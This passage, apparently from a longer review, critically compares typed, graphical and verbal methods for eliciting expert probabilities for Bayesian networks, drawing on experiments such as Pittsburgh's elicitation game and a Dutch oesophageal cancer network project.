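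Doctors would probably save a smaller percentage of their time. Each student answered the same questions three times, so by the second and third rounds much of the thinking was already done and the recorded times mostly reflected how long it took to enter the answers. Some students tried to drag a bar to an exact number such as 0.85, and a few of them would have been quicker typing. If a doctor needed an extra minute of thought per column with either method, typing would take her about 86 seconds per column, and saving 7.5 seconds would reduce that by only 9 per cent.

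### How much more accurate?

The square root of the MSE gives a typical error on the ordinary probability scale. At α = 5 this is about 0.29 for typing and 0.28 for both graphical methods. These errors are large enough that a student whose records implied 0.5 could easily answer 0.2 or 0.8 with any of the three methods. The "11% more accurate" that Wang and Druzdzel reported for the bar is a reduction in squared error, and the typical error falls by less than two percentage points. With α = 0.0001, squared error falls by only 8%.

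The evidence for this small difference is weaker than it appears from the p values. A one-tailed test counts only differences in one direction as evidence, which is reasonable when researchers have decided beforehand that the opposite result is impossible or of no interest. Wang chose a one-tailed test to see whether one method performed better than the other, but that question requires a two-tailed test. Doubling the p values gives 0.06 for the bar against typing and 0.14 for the wheel against typing. The researchers also made three comparisons of accuracy without correcting for multiple comparisons. The simplest correction requires a p value below 0.05/3, or about 0.017, and none of the accuracy results meets it, even one-tailed. The two-tailed p value for the bar's speed advantage over typing is well below 0.017, and the one for its speed advantage over the wheel is just below it, at 0.014.

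A rough estimate from the published figures suggests that the bar did not help every student. On average, a student's MSE was 0.009 lower with the bar than with typing, but a p value of 0.03 with 28 students implies that this difference had a standard deviation of about 0.025. If the differences followed a bell curve, a little over a third of the students were more accurate when they typed. The same figures imply a correlation of about 0.8 between a student's two scores, so students who did badly at typing tended to do badly with the bar too, either because they had learned little from the game or because they entered much the same answers again.

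To judge how bad the scores are, it helps to compare them with a student who has learned nothing and answers 0.5 in every column. This comparison is not part of the Pittsburgh work, and it needs an assumption about the right answers. If these are uniform on 0 to 1, her MSE is

∫₀¹ (x − 0.5)² dx = 1/12 ≈ 0.083

On that assumption, the average typed table had a slightly higher MSE (0.0850) than a table full of 0.5s (0.083), and the average table from the bar had one about 9 per cent lower (0.0758). The students may still have learned something, since answers with the same spread as the right ones and a correlation of 0.5 with them would also have an MSE of 0.083. But by this measure, a builder would gain nothing from asking someone to type such a table instead of leaving GeNIe's equal starting values in place.

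The assumption could be wrong. If most of the random numbers were near 0 or 1, always answering 0.5 would score far worse, with an MSE of up to 0.25. If most were near the middle, it would score better. The formula for the reference values also pulls them towards 0.5. With 30 sightings in every column and α = 5, each value lies a quarter closer to 0.5 than the frequency the student saw. Even if those frequencies were uniformly distributed, always answering 0.5 would then score about 0.047, much better than any of the three methods.

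This suggests that the bar could have produced a lower MSE without recording beliefs any better. When answers contain a lot of error, moving them all a little towards 0.5 lowers the MSE. GeNIe starts with equal values, so the students' bars may well have started at 0.5. A student who stopped dragging slightly too soon would then have left an answer closer to 0.5 than her belief, which would on average have lowered her MSE. A student who types has to replace the starting number entirely. This explanation would be easy to check by comparing how far the answers in the original data lay from 0.5 under each method.

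### The choice of α

Wang admits that there is no absolute guide to choosing α, and took a majority vote over the three settings. All three give the same ranking, which supports it somewhat. But all three score the same answers from the same 28 students, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between three separate experiments would be.

The formula adds α imaginary sightings to every outcome in every column. With 16 columns and two outcomes, α = 5 adds 160 imaginary sightings to the 400 to 800 real ones, and α = 10 adds 320. Wang describes both values of α as small next to the number of records. But a student with 400 records had an average of 25 sightings per column, and some columns must have had far fewer. In those columns, the reference value mostly reflects the researchers' choice of α.

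The lowest setting has the opposite problem. If a student saw a combination once and the cat went left, the reference value with α = 0.0001 is 0.9999. A sensible student might answer 0.55, because one step is little evidence. Her squared error for that column is 0.2, which adds about 0.013 to her MSE over 16 columns, more than the average difference between typing and the bar. This probably has little effect on the ranking, because her error would rise in the same way for all three methods, but it makes the scores noisier.

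Wang found that the students' answers were closer to the network's real probabilities than to the reference values when α was 0.0001, but closer to the reference values at the larger settings. Wang's explanation is that people begin with a weak belief that the outcomes are equally likely and need some evidence to give it up, as someone with a possibly loaded coin would want to see five or ten flips. This is plausible, but the lower MSE at larger settings is not good evidence for it, because raising α moves every reference value towards 0.5, which by itself makes noisy answers fit better.

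Wang also uses this idea to suggest why people overestimate small probabilities. Suppose a student starts with α = 5 and sees the cat go left once in 50 steps. Her estimate should be (5 + 1)/(10 + 50) = 0.10, five times the frequency she saw. Wang proposes correcting such estimates by subtracting the uniform part. Making this correction requires knowing how many cases the expert had seen and how strong her initial belief was. If that belief was reasonable, the correction would also make her estimate worse.

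### From students to experts

Half an hour with a game does not make a student an expert. Wang and colleagues argue that it doesn't have to, because they compare each student's answers with what that student saw, not with the truth. They accept that people with real expertise may answer differently, but assume that this would affect all three methods equally.

The first part of the reply works if the students had absorbed what they saw, but the second part is much harder to accept. The students had watched pictures move on a screen and probably had only a vague sense of how often the cat went left in most of the combinations. A specialist, by contrast, may remember reading in a journal that 15 per cent of such patients have a certain disease, and she can type that number in a few seconds without losing any information. Graphical methods seem more likely to help with vague impressions than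 with remembered figures, so the ranking of the methods might depend on where the expert's knowledge comes from.

The table was also easy to fill in with the graphical tools. With two outcomes, the pie has two slices and the bar chart two bars, so nobody had to compare six slices, read overlapping labels or use the locks. A variable with six outcomes, like Disorder, could change the result in either direction, because it makes both typing and dragging more work. The experiment also provides no evidence about how long experts take to find the right column in a large table.

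Wang and colleagues also suggest using their game to choose a method for each expert. If the best method differs from person to person, a new expert could try them all in the game and then use her most accurate one for the real network. One session probably gives too little information for this. She would give only about 16 answers with each method, the reference used to score them is itself uncertain, and the differences between her scores could easily be due to chance. She would need to repeat the test to find out whether she really does better with the bar. The test would be more practical for finding her fastest method, because timing her answers doesn't require a reference standard.

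### Later tests

The experiment seems to have no published replication. Wang, Dash and Druzdzel (2002) presented the approach in a journal article, *A method for evaluating elicitation schemes for probabilistic models*, and extended it to eliciting the network's graph. They again reported the bar as the most effective tool for probabilities. The 2004 thesis also describes 28 students, with the same average scores and times, so all the Pittsburgh accounts appear to use the same data.

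Other researchers have nevertheless repeated the ranking. In *Developing a Methodology for Eliciting Subjective Probability Estimates*, a report for NASA on judging aviation safety products, Wiegmann (2005) states that accuracy and speed were highest with the bar, followed by the wheel. Wiegmann leaves out the p values, which show no reliable difference between the wheel and typing, but adds that results across studies have often been inconsistent. For example, the report cites a 1993 study in which Whitcomb and co-workers found that people gave much the same answers with direct numbers, odds and a wheel. The project's tool was a workbook in which aviation experts typed numbers between 0 and 1.

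The closest thing to an independent test suggests the opposite. Haase, Renkewitz and Betsch (2013), in *The Measurement of Subjective Probability*, compared two numerical formats with two rating scales and a visual analogue scale, a kind of marked scale. Participants learned the probabilities either from a sequence of single events, as in the game, or from pictographs showing all the information at once. Answers given in the numerical formats generally correlated most strongly with the objective probabilities and were closest to them.

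This doesn't directly contradict the Pittsburgh result. A bar that fills up against a scale from 0 to 1 gives more guidance than a typical analogue scale. Haase and colleagues also compared answers with objective probabilities, rather than with what a Bayesian learner would conclude from each person's experience. They found that the differences between formats depended partly on how people had learned the probabilities, and that every format did better when people had learned them from pictographs.

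Small details of a graphical tool can also affect accuracy. In *Further perceptions of probability*, one group had to grab and drag the slider for every change, while for another group it followed the mouse. Among people who knew that the probability might change, those who had to drag had a mean error of 0.16, compared with 0.26 for the others. Among people who had not been told, those who had to drag had a slightly larger error, 0.31 compared with 0.28. The bar's lead of less than two percentage points in Pittsburgh could therefore easily be due to the version of GeNIe used there and not to bars in general.

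## Experiments on typing, sliders and drawing for whole distributions

The cat-and-mouse game needed only one number per column, but a column for six liver diseases needs five, and their sum can't exceed 1. Economists and psychologists have tested tools for a very similar task, such as asking people how likely inflation is to fall in each of several ranges, called bins. Entering probabilities for seven bins is the same as filling in one column of a CPT for a variable with seven values, except that bins have a natural order and diseases don't.

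### Copying a distribution from the screen

Crosetto and de Haan (2023), in *Comparing input interfaces to elicit belief distributions*, compared typing with three graphical tools. In June 2022 they recruited 372 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and gave each of them one tool:

- Typed boxes, with a number for each bin (91 people).
- Sliders, one for each bin (91 people).
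- A parametric tool, modelled on the one at the forecasting site Metaculus (95 people). It shows a bell-shaped curve with three handles, which set its position, its width and how far it leans to one side.
- Click-and-Drag, which Crosetto and de Haan designed themselves (95 people). The user clicks to place points, the program joins them with straight lines, and the height of the line gives the probability of each bin.

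Participants saw a small bar chart in the corner of the screen and had to reproduce it in a larger frame. They did this for 24 charts. Each chart had a symmetrical hump, a lopsided hump, two humps, or two humps with random noise added, and each shape came in versions with 7, 15 and 30 bins. They had 45 seconds for each of the first twelve charts and 15 seconds for each of the rest, and could not move on early. They earned more for closer copies.

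If p is the probability a participant entered for a bin and t is the target, the score is

100 × (1 − Σ |p − t|)

Suppose the target is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the participant enters 0.6, 0.24 and 0.16. The absolute differences add up to 0.20, so the score is 80. Misplaced probability counts twice, once where it is missing and once where it is surplus, so a score of 80 means a tenth of the probability is in the wrong bins. An empty answer scores 0.

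Over all 24 charts, Click-and-Drag averaged 61, sliders 49, the parametric tool 47 and typing 43. Crosetto and de Haan conclude that their tool outperformed the others, and on the overall average it did. But the ranking depends heavily on the number of bins and the time limit, as these averages over the four shapes show:

| Time limit and bins | Seconds per bin | Typing | Sliders | Click-and-Drag | Parametric tool |
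|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds, 7 bins | 6.4 | 76 | 80 | 72 | 49 |
| 45 seconds, 15 bins | 3.0 | 55 | 67 | 68 | 47 |
| 45 seconds, 30 bins | 1.5 | 25 | 35 | 58 | 50 |
| 15 seconds, 7 bins | 2.1 | 53 | 61 | 65 | 47 |
| 15 seconds, 15 bins | 1.0 | 31 | 38 | 55 | 45 |
| 15 seconds, 30 bins | 0.5 | 15 | 16 | 46 | 45 |

The top row is the closest to filling in a CPT, because most variables have few values and the expert isn't timed. In that row, sliders came first, typing second and Click-and-Drag third. The small gap between sliders and typing could be chance, but the gap of about 9 points between sliders and Click-and-Drag is probably real.

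Further down the table, the scores for typing and sliders mostly follow the seconds available per bin, which suggests that people ran out of time. A doctor who needed longer would carry on typing. Unfinished answers score very badly because the software rescales whatever a participant has entered to total 100%. If someone copies the left half of a symmetrical chart perfectly and then runs out of time, the rescaled answer has twice the right amount on the left and nothing on the right. The formula gives that a score of 0, the same as an empty screen.

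The deadline also means the experiment has no completion times like those from Pittsburgh. Instead, Crosetto and de Haan measured speed by tracking how the score rose with each click. In the 15-second rounds, people using Click-and-Drag had about 20 points after five seconds, while those typing or using sliders had about 3. Click-and-Drag users can draw a hump across any number of bins with a few clicks, whereas typing and sliders require a separate action for each bin. Scores with the parametric tool barely rose with extra time, because it starts with a bell curve that already earns points and its three handles cannot produce two humps.

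### What copying leaves out

The target stayed on the screen throughout, so participants didn't have to remember or judge anything. This is useful for testing an interface, because any error must come from reading the chart or operating the tool. But it leaves out deciding what to believe, which experts find the hardest part of elicitation. A tool could be excellent for copying and still lead people to think badly about their answer, or the reverse.

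Copying a picture is also easier with some tools than with others. Participants who typed had to turn the height of each bar into a number, while those with Click-and-Drag could trace the outline. An expert who remembers a published figure of 15 per cent has to do the reverse when using a graphical tool, turning the number into a height.

Crosetto and de Haan did include one task without a target. They asked participants for the probability of each possible maximum temperature in New York City on 4 July 2022, two weeks ahead, in 31 bins from 60°F to 120°F. Among those who answered, 8.5 per cent of the slider group and 6.7 per cent of the typing group put all their probability in a single bin. Nobody did so with the two curve-based tools. The people who used a single bin probably wanted to avoid filling in the other 30, since it is hard to believe they were certain of the temperature to within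 two degrees. If so, the tedium of using these tools changed the beliefs that were recorded.

The drawn distributions were smoother and scored better against the actual temperature, 85°F. On a scoring rule that rewards probability in the right bin and penalises concentrated guesses, Click-and-Drag averaged 0.530, the parametric tool 0.507, sliders 0.472 and typing 0.464. These differences don't mean much, because a participant who gave all 31 bins equal probability would have scored about 0.516, higher than the averages for three of the four tools. Some of the smoothness also comes from the program, which draws straight lines between a few points whatever the user believes about the bins in between.

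### Abandoned screens and users' ratings

Many participants gave up on some of the 24 charts. Crosetto and de Haan counted a chart as abandoned if the person had done little or nothing and had improved the score by less than 5 points. They also asked for ratings from 1 to 7, on which lower is better:

| | Typing | Sliders | Click-and-Drag | Parametric tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts abandoned, out of 24 | 4.1 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 11.4 |
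| People who abandoned none | 5% | 26% | 45% | 0% |
| Hard to use | 4.16 | 3.95 | 3.77 | 4.51 |
| Frustrating | 4.24 | 3.74 | 3.59 | 4.28 |
| Difficult to understand | 3.43 | 3.41 | 3.48 | 4.05 |

People abandoned four times as many charts with typed boxes as with Click-and-Drag, but rated typing only 0.65 points more frustrating, the only significant difference between the two in the ratings. Click-and-Drag was rated better than the parametric tool on all three questions, but its small leads over sliders could be due to chance. Participants gave their ratings straight after the 15-second rounds, when anyone who had been trying to type 30 numbers had good reason to feel frustrated. They might have rated typing more favourably after filling in seven bins at their own pace.

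Excluding everyone who abandoned more than three charts changes the ranking of the methods for small tables. With seven bins and both time limits combined, the remaining people scored 74 with typing, 72 with sliders and 70 with Click-and-Drag. But this keeps only 47 of the 91 people who typed, compared with 90 of the 95 who drew, so the typing group now contains mainly its most diligent members. Only two people who used the parametric tool remained. The comparison is still interesting for someone building a network, because an expert who has agreed to fill in a table is presumably more like the 47 who remained in the typing group than those who were excluded.

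### Balls and sliders

Hu and Simmons (2024), in *Different methods elicit different belief distributions*, compared two graphical tools in 10 preregistered studies with 14,553 participants, who had to work from memory or opinion. With the Distribution Builder, users place a fixed number of balls in bins one at a time, and the stacks form a bar chart. With sliders, users set one scale for each bin. Hu and Simmons found the Distribution Builder more accurate, but results were mixed when the true distribution was right-skewed, with most of its weight in the low bins.

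In most of the studies, participants watched 50 numbers flash past, such as the resting heart rates of 50 adults, and then reproduced their distribution. Hu and Simmons measured the average error per bin. In the sixth study, which had 1,905 participants, this was about 2.5 with balls and 2.8 with sliders. The published benchmarks imply eight bins, so a typical participant put roughly 10 of the 50 numbers in the wrong bins when using balls and 11 when using sliders.

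A flat answer would also have misplaced about 11, so slider users were no more accurate on average than someone who ignored the numbers and set every slider to the same height. In the fifth study, where participants took in the information without being told to memorise it, answers given with either tool had about twice the error of a flat answer when the true distribution was symmetrical. Errors of this size come mostly from memory, and the choice of tool changed them by around a tenth.

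Practice affected error more than the choice of tool did. In the second study, 974 people each used both the sliders and the balls. The sliders had 0.39 more error than the balls when people used them first, and 0.14 less when people used them second. If practice helped both tools equally, it reduced error by about 0.27, while using the balls instead of the sliders reduced it by only about 0.12. If everyone had used the balls first, the sliders could easily have looked more accurate.

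### Why sliders drift towards the first bin

Hu and Simmons traced the sliders' disadvantage to where people start. In one study, 57 per cent of slider users began with the first bin, compared with 42 per cent of people placing balls. Slider users also tended to leave too much probability in that bin. When 2,891 people predicted how others would answer survey questions, they assigned it 5.6 per cent of the probability with horizontal sliders, 4.3 per cent with vertical sliders and 3.1 per cent with balls.

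This explains the exception for right-skewed distributions, because extra weight in the first bins does little harm when most of the weight belongs there. Hu and Simmons confirmed that the position on the screen was responsible by listing the bins from highest to lowest, which shifted probability towards the high bins that now came first. The average answer with sliders rose from 76.4 to 77.7 for a distribution with a true mean of 79, and from 68.9 to 69.9 for one with a true mean of 67.

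The two tools also produced different spreads, but not always in the same direction. When people forecast weights, ages, temperatures and walking times, sliders gave significantly wider distributions in five of eight comparisons. In the memory studies the spreads were mostly similar, though sliders gave a significantly narrower one in one case. So no simple correction, such as shrinking every slider distribution, would work.

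Hu and Simmons tested two remedies, with disappointing results. They thought that placing balls one by one might make people think harder, so they offered 976 participants up to a dollar to revise their answers. Errors fell by 0.10 with both tools, and the gap stayed the same. They then told some participants to start with the bin they thought most likely, which resembles the habit Wang and Druzdzel noticed in experts of judging small values against a large one. The average error rose from 2.71 to 3.36 with balls and from 2.95 to 3.56 with sliders. Participants who started with their most likely bin put 34 per cent of the probability there, compared with 26 per cent for the others and a correct figure of 22 per cent. The instruction came with extra pages to read and a sentence to type, so some of the added error may come from forgetting. Still, a program should probably not make experts begin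 with the most likely outcome until someone has tested this on beliefs they already hold.

One measurement comes close to showing how faithfully each tool records what people believe. After giving a distribution for the percentage of people who would choose an option, the 2,891 participants also said which option would win and how confident they were. A person who is 80 per cent sure that most people will choose tea should have put about 80 per cent of the probability on the half of the scale where tea wins. The average mismatch was 19 percentage points with balls, 22 with horizontal sliders and 23 with vertical ones. Among people using horizontal sliders, 27 per cent had not put more probability on the side they then predicted than on the other side, compared with 20 per cent of those using balls. At least one of these people's two answers must misreport what they thought. Only the tool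 differed between the groups, so the sliders probably caused the higher rate.

### Building a distribution or describing it

*Lay understanding of probability distributions* (Goldstein and Rothschild, 2014) reports a much larger advantage for a graphical method. Its 619 participants watched 100 numbers between 1 and 10, each for 0.6 seconds, and then described what another 100 draws would look like. One group placed 100 balls in ten bins. Another typed answers to seven questions about the draws arranged in order of size, such as the value of the 11th ball from the left. Other groups typed the mean or a range.

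The average error for the seven positions was 0.94 with the balls and 2.09 with typed answers. Participants got 49 per cent of positions exactly right with the balls and 26 per cent with typing. The balls also gave more realistic uncertainty ranges. Ranges meant to hold 80 per cent of the numbers held 82 per cent when Goldstein and Rothschild took them from the stacks of balls and 48 per cent when they took them from the typed positions. Showing the numbers in a different order changed the typed answers by 1.2 on average and the answers given with balls by 0.4.

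The groups answered different questions, so this result does not show that dragging is better than typing. "How many balls will have a 3 on them?" is easier than "What will the 11th ball from the left be?", and nobody typed an answer to the easier question. About 60 per cent of the people who typed values for positions gave an impossible order, such as a 26th ball smaller than the 11th, which the stacks of balls rule out. After Goldstein and Rothschild excluded those people, the typed answers still had 26 per cent more error than the answers given with balls, so confusion accounts for much of the gap but perhaps not all of it.

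Filling in a CPT already involves the easier kind of question, because the doctor estimates how many of these patients have each disease, whether she types or drags. The experiment therefore supports asking for the probability of every value instead of a few summary figures, but it provides very little evidence about how she should enter them.

### Entering a number that is already known

When people know the exact number, typing is faster than using a slider. In a telephone survey of North Carolina voters in August 2012, more than 80 student interviewers recorded about 800 responses. The software randomly gave them a slider or a text box for the respondent's age, and a slider, a text box or a row of buttons for household size. Recording an age took 8.7 seconds with the slider and 7.4 with the box. For household size, the slider took 7.9 seconds, the box 7.3 and the buttons 7.0. The slider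 was slower even though it started at likely answers, 40 for age and 1 for household size. The recorded ages were about the same with either method.

The bar was faster than typing in Pittsburgh, probably because the students had only vague impressions to enter, whereas an interviewer who has just heard "fifty-three" has to find 53 on a slider. If dragging took 1.27 seconds longer than typing for each of HEPAR's 3,700 numbers, as it did for entering ages, it would add about 78 minutes to the whole network, which is tolerable for a job of that size.

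### Describing a curve with a few handles

Another way to save work is to ask for fewer numbers and calculate the rest with a formula. Gonzalez-Fernandez, Bosch-Rosa and Meissner tried this with a representative US sample in *Direct Elicitation of Parametric Belief Distributions* (2025). Participants first gave the lowest and highest inflation they expected, then moved two sliders, for the mean and variance, and watched the resulting curve change.

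The curve is a beta distribution, a flexible family on a fixed range. If the range runs from 0 to 1 and the user sets a mean m and a variance v, the two parameters a and b of the curve follow from

a + b = m(1 − m)/v − 1 and a = m(a + b)

Suppose someone expects inflation between 0 and 10 per cent, with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. On the rescaled range, m is 0.4 and v is 0.04, which gives a + b = 5, so a = 2 and b = 3. These four answers determine the probability of every possible range.

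Compared with typed probabilities for bins, the format that the New York Federal Reserve uses in its consumer survey, the two-slider method gave higher average inflation expectations and much smaller standard deviations. Participants found it easier and more engaging, and its distributions agreed better with their single best guesses. Some of that agreement may arise because a person who sets the mean directly is nearly stating a best guess. Smaller standard deviations do not by themselves show that the answers were better. Boctor, Coibion and colleagues (2024), in *On Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions of Expectations*, compared bins with questions about scenarios in a large survey of American households. They found that the same person's answers differed between the two, which makes bins a doubtful standard for judging other methods.

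Handles are not always easy to use either. Participants in Crosetto and de Haan's experiment disliked the three-handled curve more than any other tool, though they were copying charts that it often could not reproduce. In *Input Controls for Entering Uncertain Data*, Greis, Schuff and colleagues (2017) gave 30 people sliders with increasing numbers of adjustable parts. An adjustable range took 31 seconds to set. Adding a handle for the peak raised this to 46 seconds, and two more handles for the shape raised it to 63, with no significant gain in accuracy. People seem willing to tolerate about two or three handles at most.

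### From ordered bins to a column of diseases

All the curve-based tools depend on the order of the bins, because they save work by relying on neighbouring bins having similar probabilities. That is reasonable for 84°F and 86°F, but active hepatitis and active chronic hepatitis are neighbours in the HEPAR table only because someone listed them that way. For patients with gallstones who take no harmful drugs, the probabilities in the column are 0.004, 0.191, 0.004, 0.038, 0.038 and 0.725. The six diseases have no meaningful mean or variance, so the two-slider method cannot be used, and with Click-and-Drag the expert would have to place a point for almost every disease. Crosetto and de Haan point out that sliders, and even typing, would do well on a target with all its probability in two bins.

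Their noisy charts are the best hint of how the methods handle irregular columns. With 45 seconds and seven bins, sliders scored 85 on these charts, typing 78, Click-and-Drag 68 and the parametric tool 31. With 15 bins, about as many as the 16 values of Disorder in the full HEPAR, sliders scored 74, typing 63, Click-and-Drag 62 and the parametric tool 40. Sliders therefore look like the better graphical choice for unordered outcomes, and Click-and-Drag's success with 30 smooth bins doesn't extend to them. That success would apply to a variable such as tumour length if the modeller had divided it into many small ranges.

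With more than two outcomes, the method of making the probabilities sum to 1 can determine which tool performs best. Crosetto and de Haan's software rescaled the entries for both typing and sliders, so a participant could type 5, 3 and 2 and the program would convert them to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. This removed one of the main nuisances of typing, so typing would probably do worse in a program where users have to reach 100% themselves. None of the experiments in this section tested GeNIe's locks, or its self-adjusting bars with more than two outcomes.

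Balls keep the total right without rescaling, since the user has a fixed supply. They suit common outcomes better than rare ones. With 100 balls the smallest step is 0.01, so an expert has to enter the two values of 0.004 as either 0.01 or 0. With 50 balls the step is 0.02. Balls are also slow, since the eight columns for Disorder would take 800 placements at 100 balls a column.

Of the findings from these studies, software designers should worry most about the pull towards the first bin, since it needs only a list of sliders and a user who starts at the top. It could be worse in a CPT, where the same disease heads the list in every column and would collect a little extra probability each time. The added 2.5 percentage points that Hu and Simmons measured would be minor for a disease with a probability of 0.3, but would multiply a probability of 0.004 by about seven. Nobody has tested whether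 this happens to doctors. A program could check by asking the expert to repeat a few columns with the diseases in a different order, then comparing her two answers. The way the list groups the diseases also affects the answers, but reordering the list would not reveal that effect.

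## Case reports with practising experts

No one in those experiments was building a Bayesian network. The fullest account of specialists building one comes from the Netherlands Cancer Institute, which treated about 80 patients a year for oesophageal cancer. Doctors chose treatments by a standard protocol. About three-quarters of patients responded well, and the rest developed complications of varying severity. To tailor treatment to each patient, researchers at Utrecht University and two of the institute's cancer specialists set out to build a network with over 70 variables and more than 4,000 probabilities.

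They began with the part that predicts the cancer's stage, which summarises how deeply the tumour has grown into the oesophagus wall and how far it has spread. This part needed 900 probabilities for 39 variables (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 2002, *Probabilities for a probabilistic network*). The institute had too few patient records to supply them. Published studies often gave a probability the wrong way round, such as the share of patients who smoke when the network needed the share of smokers who develop the disease. So the two specialists had to supply the numbers, although they had little or no experience of expressing their knowledge as probabilities.

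### A year of failed attempts

The team spent more than a year, on and off, trying standard methods. One used a horizontal line with anchors at 0, 50 and 100, on which the specialists marked all the probabilities of a distribution so that they could compare them. For patients with a certain kind of large tumour, for example, they had to make four marks, showing how many could swallow solid food, puréed food, only liquids, or nothing. The specialists complained that the line gave them "very little to go by", and they tended to arrange their marks in a visually pleasing way, a known problem with such scales.

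The line may not have been the only cause of this. The questions were in mathematical notation, which the specialists still found confusing after several interviews.

Rewording the questions as frequencies did not help with such a rare disease. The team also tried reference lotteries. *Probabilities for a Probabilistic Network*, a technical report on the project by van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues (2001), describes one in which the specialists would win a two-week holiday if a patient's tumour was longer than 10 cm and a chocolate bar if it was not. The specialists found many of the gambles hard to imagine because the situations were rare or unethical. Van der Gaag and colleagues think that more training would have prevented some of these difficulties, but would not have made the methods fast enough for thousands of probabilities.

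The team came closest to direct numerical entry with the frequency question. They don't mention trying the simplest alternative, asking a plainly worded question and letting the specialists state a percentage.

### The method that worked

The team's new method put every question into words. A typical one described a patient with a polypoid tumour (one that grows outwards like a polyp) less than 5 cm long, and asked how likely it was that the tumour had reached the muscle layer of the oesophageal wall but gone no further. Beside each question was a vertical line with seven anchors in both words and numbers:

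| Words | Number |
|---|---|
| (almost) certain | 100 |
| probable | 85 |
| expected | 75 |
| fifty-fifty | 50 |
| uncertain | 25 |
| improbable | 15 |
| (almost) impossible | 0 |

The anchors came from four studies. In the first, people listed the Dutch expressions they commonly used for probabilities, and the researchers kept the seven most frequent. In the second, other people ranked these expressions and largely agreed on the order. In the third, people judged how close in meaning each pair of expressions was. The researchers fixed "certain" at 100 and "impossible" at 0, then used these judgements to place the other five. In the fourth, people made the same decisions whether they received the probabilities in words or numbers. The researchers still did not regard the words as exact translations of the numbers, so they printed the words near the numbers rather than level with them.

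Each probability now had its own line. The team printed two or three questions on a page, and the specialists spread all the pages for one distribution across the table. They began with the probabilities they found easiest and divided the remaining probability among the harder ones. In the later interviews, they checked for themselves that their answers were consistent.

The specialists also found a shortcut. After giving the probabilities for polypoid tumours, they remarked that patients with ulcerating tumours of the same length were "10% worse off". The team called such a statement a trend. They took this one to mean that, in each group of patients, a tenth would have had a tumour one level deeper. If x₁ to x₄ are the probabilities of the four depths for polypoid tumours, from shallowest to deepest, those for ulcerating tumours are

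y₁ = 0.9x₁, y₂ = 0.9x₂ + 0.1x₁, y₃ = 0.9x₃ + 0.1x₂, y₄ = x₄ + 0.1x₃

If the first distribution is 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.10, the trend changes it to 0.18, 0.29, 0.39 and 0.14, which also sums to 1. The specialists gave trends for 12 variables, and the team used these trends to calculate 241 of the 900 probabilities.

### How long it took

The two specialists needed five interviews of about two hours each. They discussed every question and marked an answer they both accepted, giving 150 to 175 probabilities an hour. The rest of the time went on explanation and instruction. The first account of the project, *How to Elicit Many Probabilities*, gives the period as two months, but van der Gaag and colleagues gave it as fifteen months in 2001.

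The hourly rate does not include the researchers' own time. They spent about ten hours preparing each interview and two to five hours processing the answers, a total of 60 to 75 hours for ten hours with the specialists. Software could do most of this work, since a program can generate the questions and store the answers.

Many of the answers also required little thought. Of the 659 probabilities the specialists gave directly, 364 were exactly 0 or 1 and 295 lay in between. Some of the 0s and 1s followed from definitions. For example, all 144 entries in the table for the cancer's stage are 0 or 1, because the stage is defined by how deep the tumour is and where it has spread.

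Outside the stage table, about a quarter of the network's entries are 0. Some of these combinations may be impossible, but the bottom of the scale is labelled "(almost) impossible", so a specialist who meant 1 in 200 could reasonably have put a mark there. The network would then give zero probability to something the specialist thought was only rare, as with the one-pixel steps of a short bar. The scale has no other anchor below 15, although 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10 were the most common values in the network after 0 and 1.

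Van der Gaag and colleagues suspected that the anchors attracted answers, because 20 per cent of the direct answers between 0 and 1 fell exactly on an anchor. This is weak evidence. Five of the 19 multiples of 5 between 0 and 100 are anchors, so someone who rounded to the nearest 5 and used all the multiples equally would land on an anchor 26 per cent of the time.

In a written evaluation, the specialists called the method much easier than any they had used before. They relied on words when they were unsure and on numbers when the type of patient was familiar. They said that cancer doctors avoid the word "impossible" and use "improbable" for chances of 5 per cent or less. "Improbable" is near 15 on the scale, but the specialists could see the numbers and mark what they meant. They asked for an extra anchor at 40, although they answered 40 only seven times.

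### Testing the answers on patients

The team had held back the records of 156 patients treated at the institute years earlier, which were enough to estimate 368 of the 900 probabilities. The specialists' number fell within the 95% confidence interval around the estimate for 250 of those 368 (68 per cent).

It is hard to say whether 68 per cent is good. The intervals were generally wide enough to make matches easy, averaging 0.25. But the formula gives an interval of zero width whenever the frequency in the records is exactly 0 or 1. If none of five patients had a symptom and the specialists had put its probability at 0.02, their sensible answer counted as a mismatch. This probably happened often, because the network has so many small probabilities.

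The trends matched the records less well. Of the 23 the team could check, only nine matched in both direction and size. Many of these checks relied on very few patients, so the team drew no firm conclusion.

In the main test of the whole network, the researchers entered each patient's symptoms and test results and compared the network's most likely cancer stage with the recorded one. The two matched for 80 of the 156 patients, or 51 per cent. The team looked for the causes of the mismatches and found several problems with the records. The specialists decided that the recorded stage was wrong for ten patients. For some others, the recorded stage was based on what surgeons found during an operation, while the test results came from before it. Many records also included whether the cancer had spread to certain lymph nodes but not which test had shown this, and the network had no suitable variable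 for entering such facts.

The team corrected the records, added three variables for diagnostic tests and ran the comparison again. This time the network was right for 132 patients, or 85 per cent. In 2001 van der Gaag and colleagues broke the results down by stage:

| Recorded stage | Patients | Correct | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2 | 2 | none |
| IIA | 38 | 37 | 1 placed in III |
| IIB | 4 | 0 | 1 placed in IIA, 3 in III |
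| III | 47 | 35 | 1 placed in I, 11 in IIA |
| IVA | 39 | 35 | 4 placed in III |
| IVB | 26 | 23 | 3 placed in III |

Always answering "stage III" would have been right for only 30 per cent of the patients, so the network had clearly captured a good deal of knowledge. But 20 of its 24 errors rated the cancer as less advanced than the records did. In a system meant to help choose treatments, this is more worrying than an even split between overestimates and underestimates would be.

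The 85 per cent also somewhat overstates the network's accuracy. The stage follows by rule from the depth and spread of the tumour, so entering a recorded fact about its spread gives the network part of the answer. In the second test the researchers entered an average of 0.4 extra facts per patient. Correcting only the records of patients whose stage the network had got wrong would also tend to raise the score. In 2001 they described examining those patients, but in 2002 they stated that they had examined and corrected every patient's record.

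### Why the scale cannot take all the credit

The team report that they did not change the existing probabilities between the two tests. The score rose from 51 to 85 per cent because they corrected the records, added variables and entered more facts. Most of the gain was in stage IVA, where the network went from 6 correct out of 42 to 35 out of 39. If the same elicited numbers can produce either score, neither score is strong evidence about the elicitation method. A good score could also be due more to the specialists' knowledge than to the scale.

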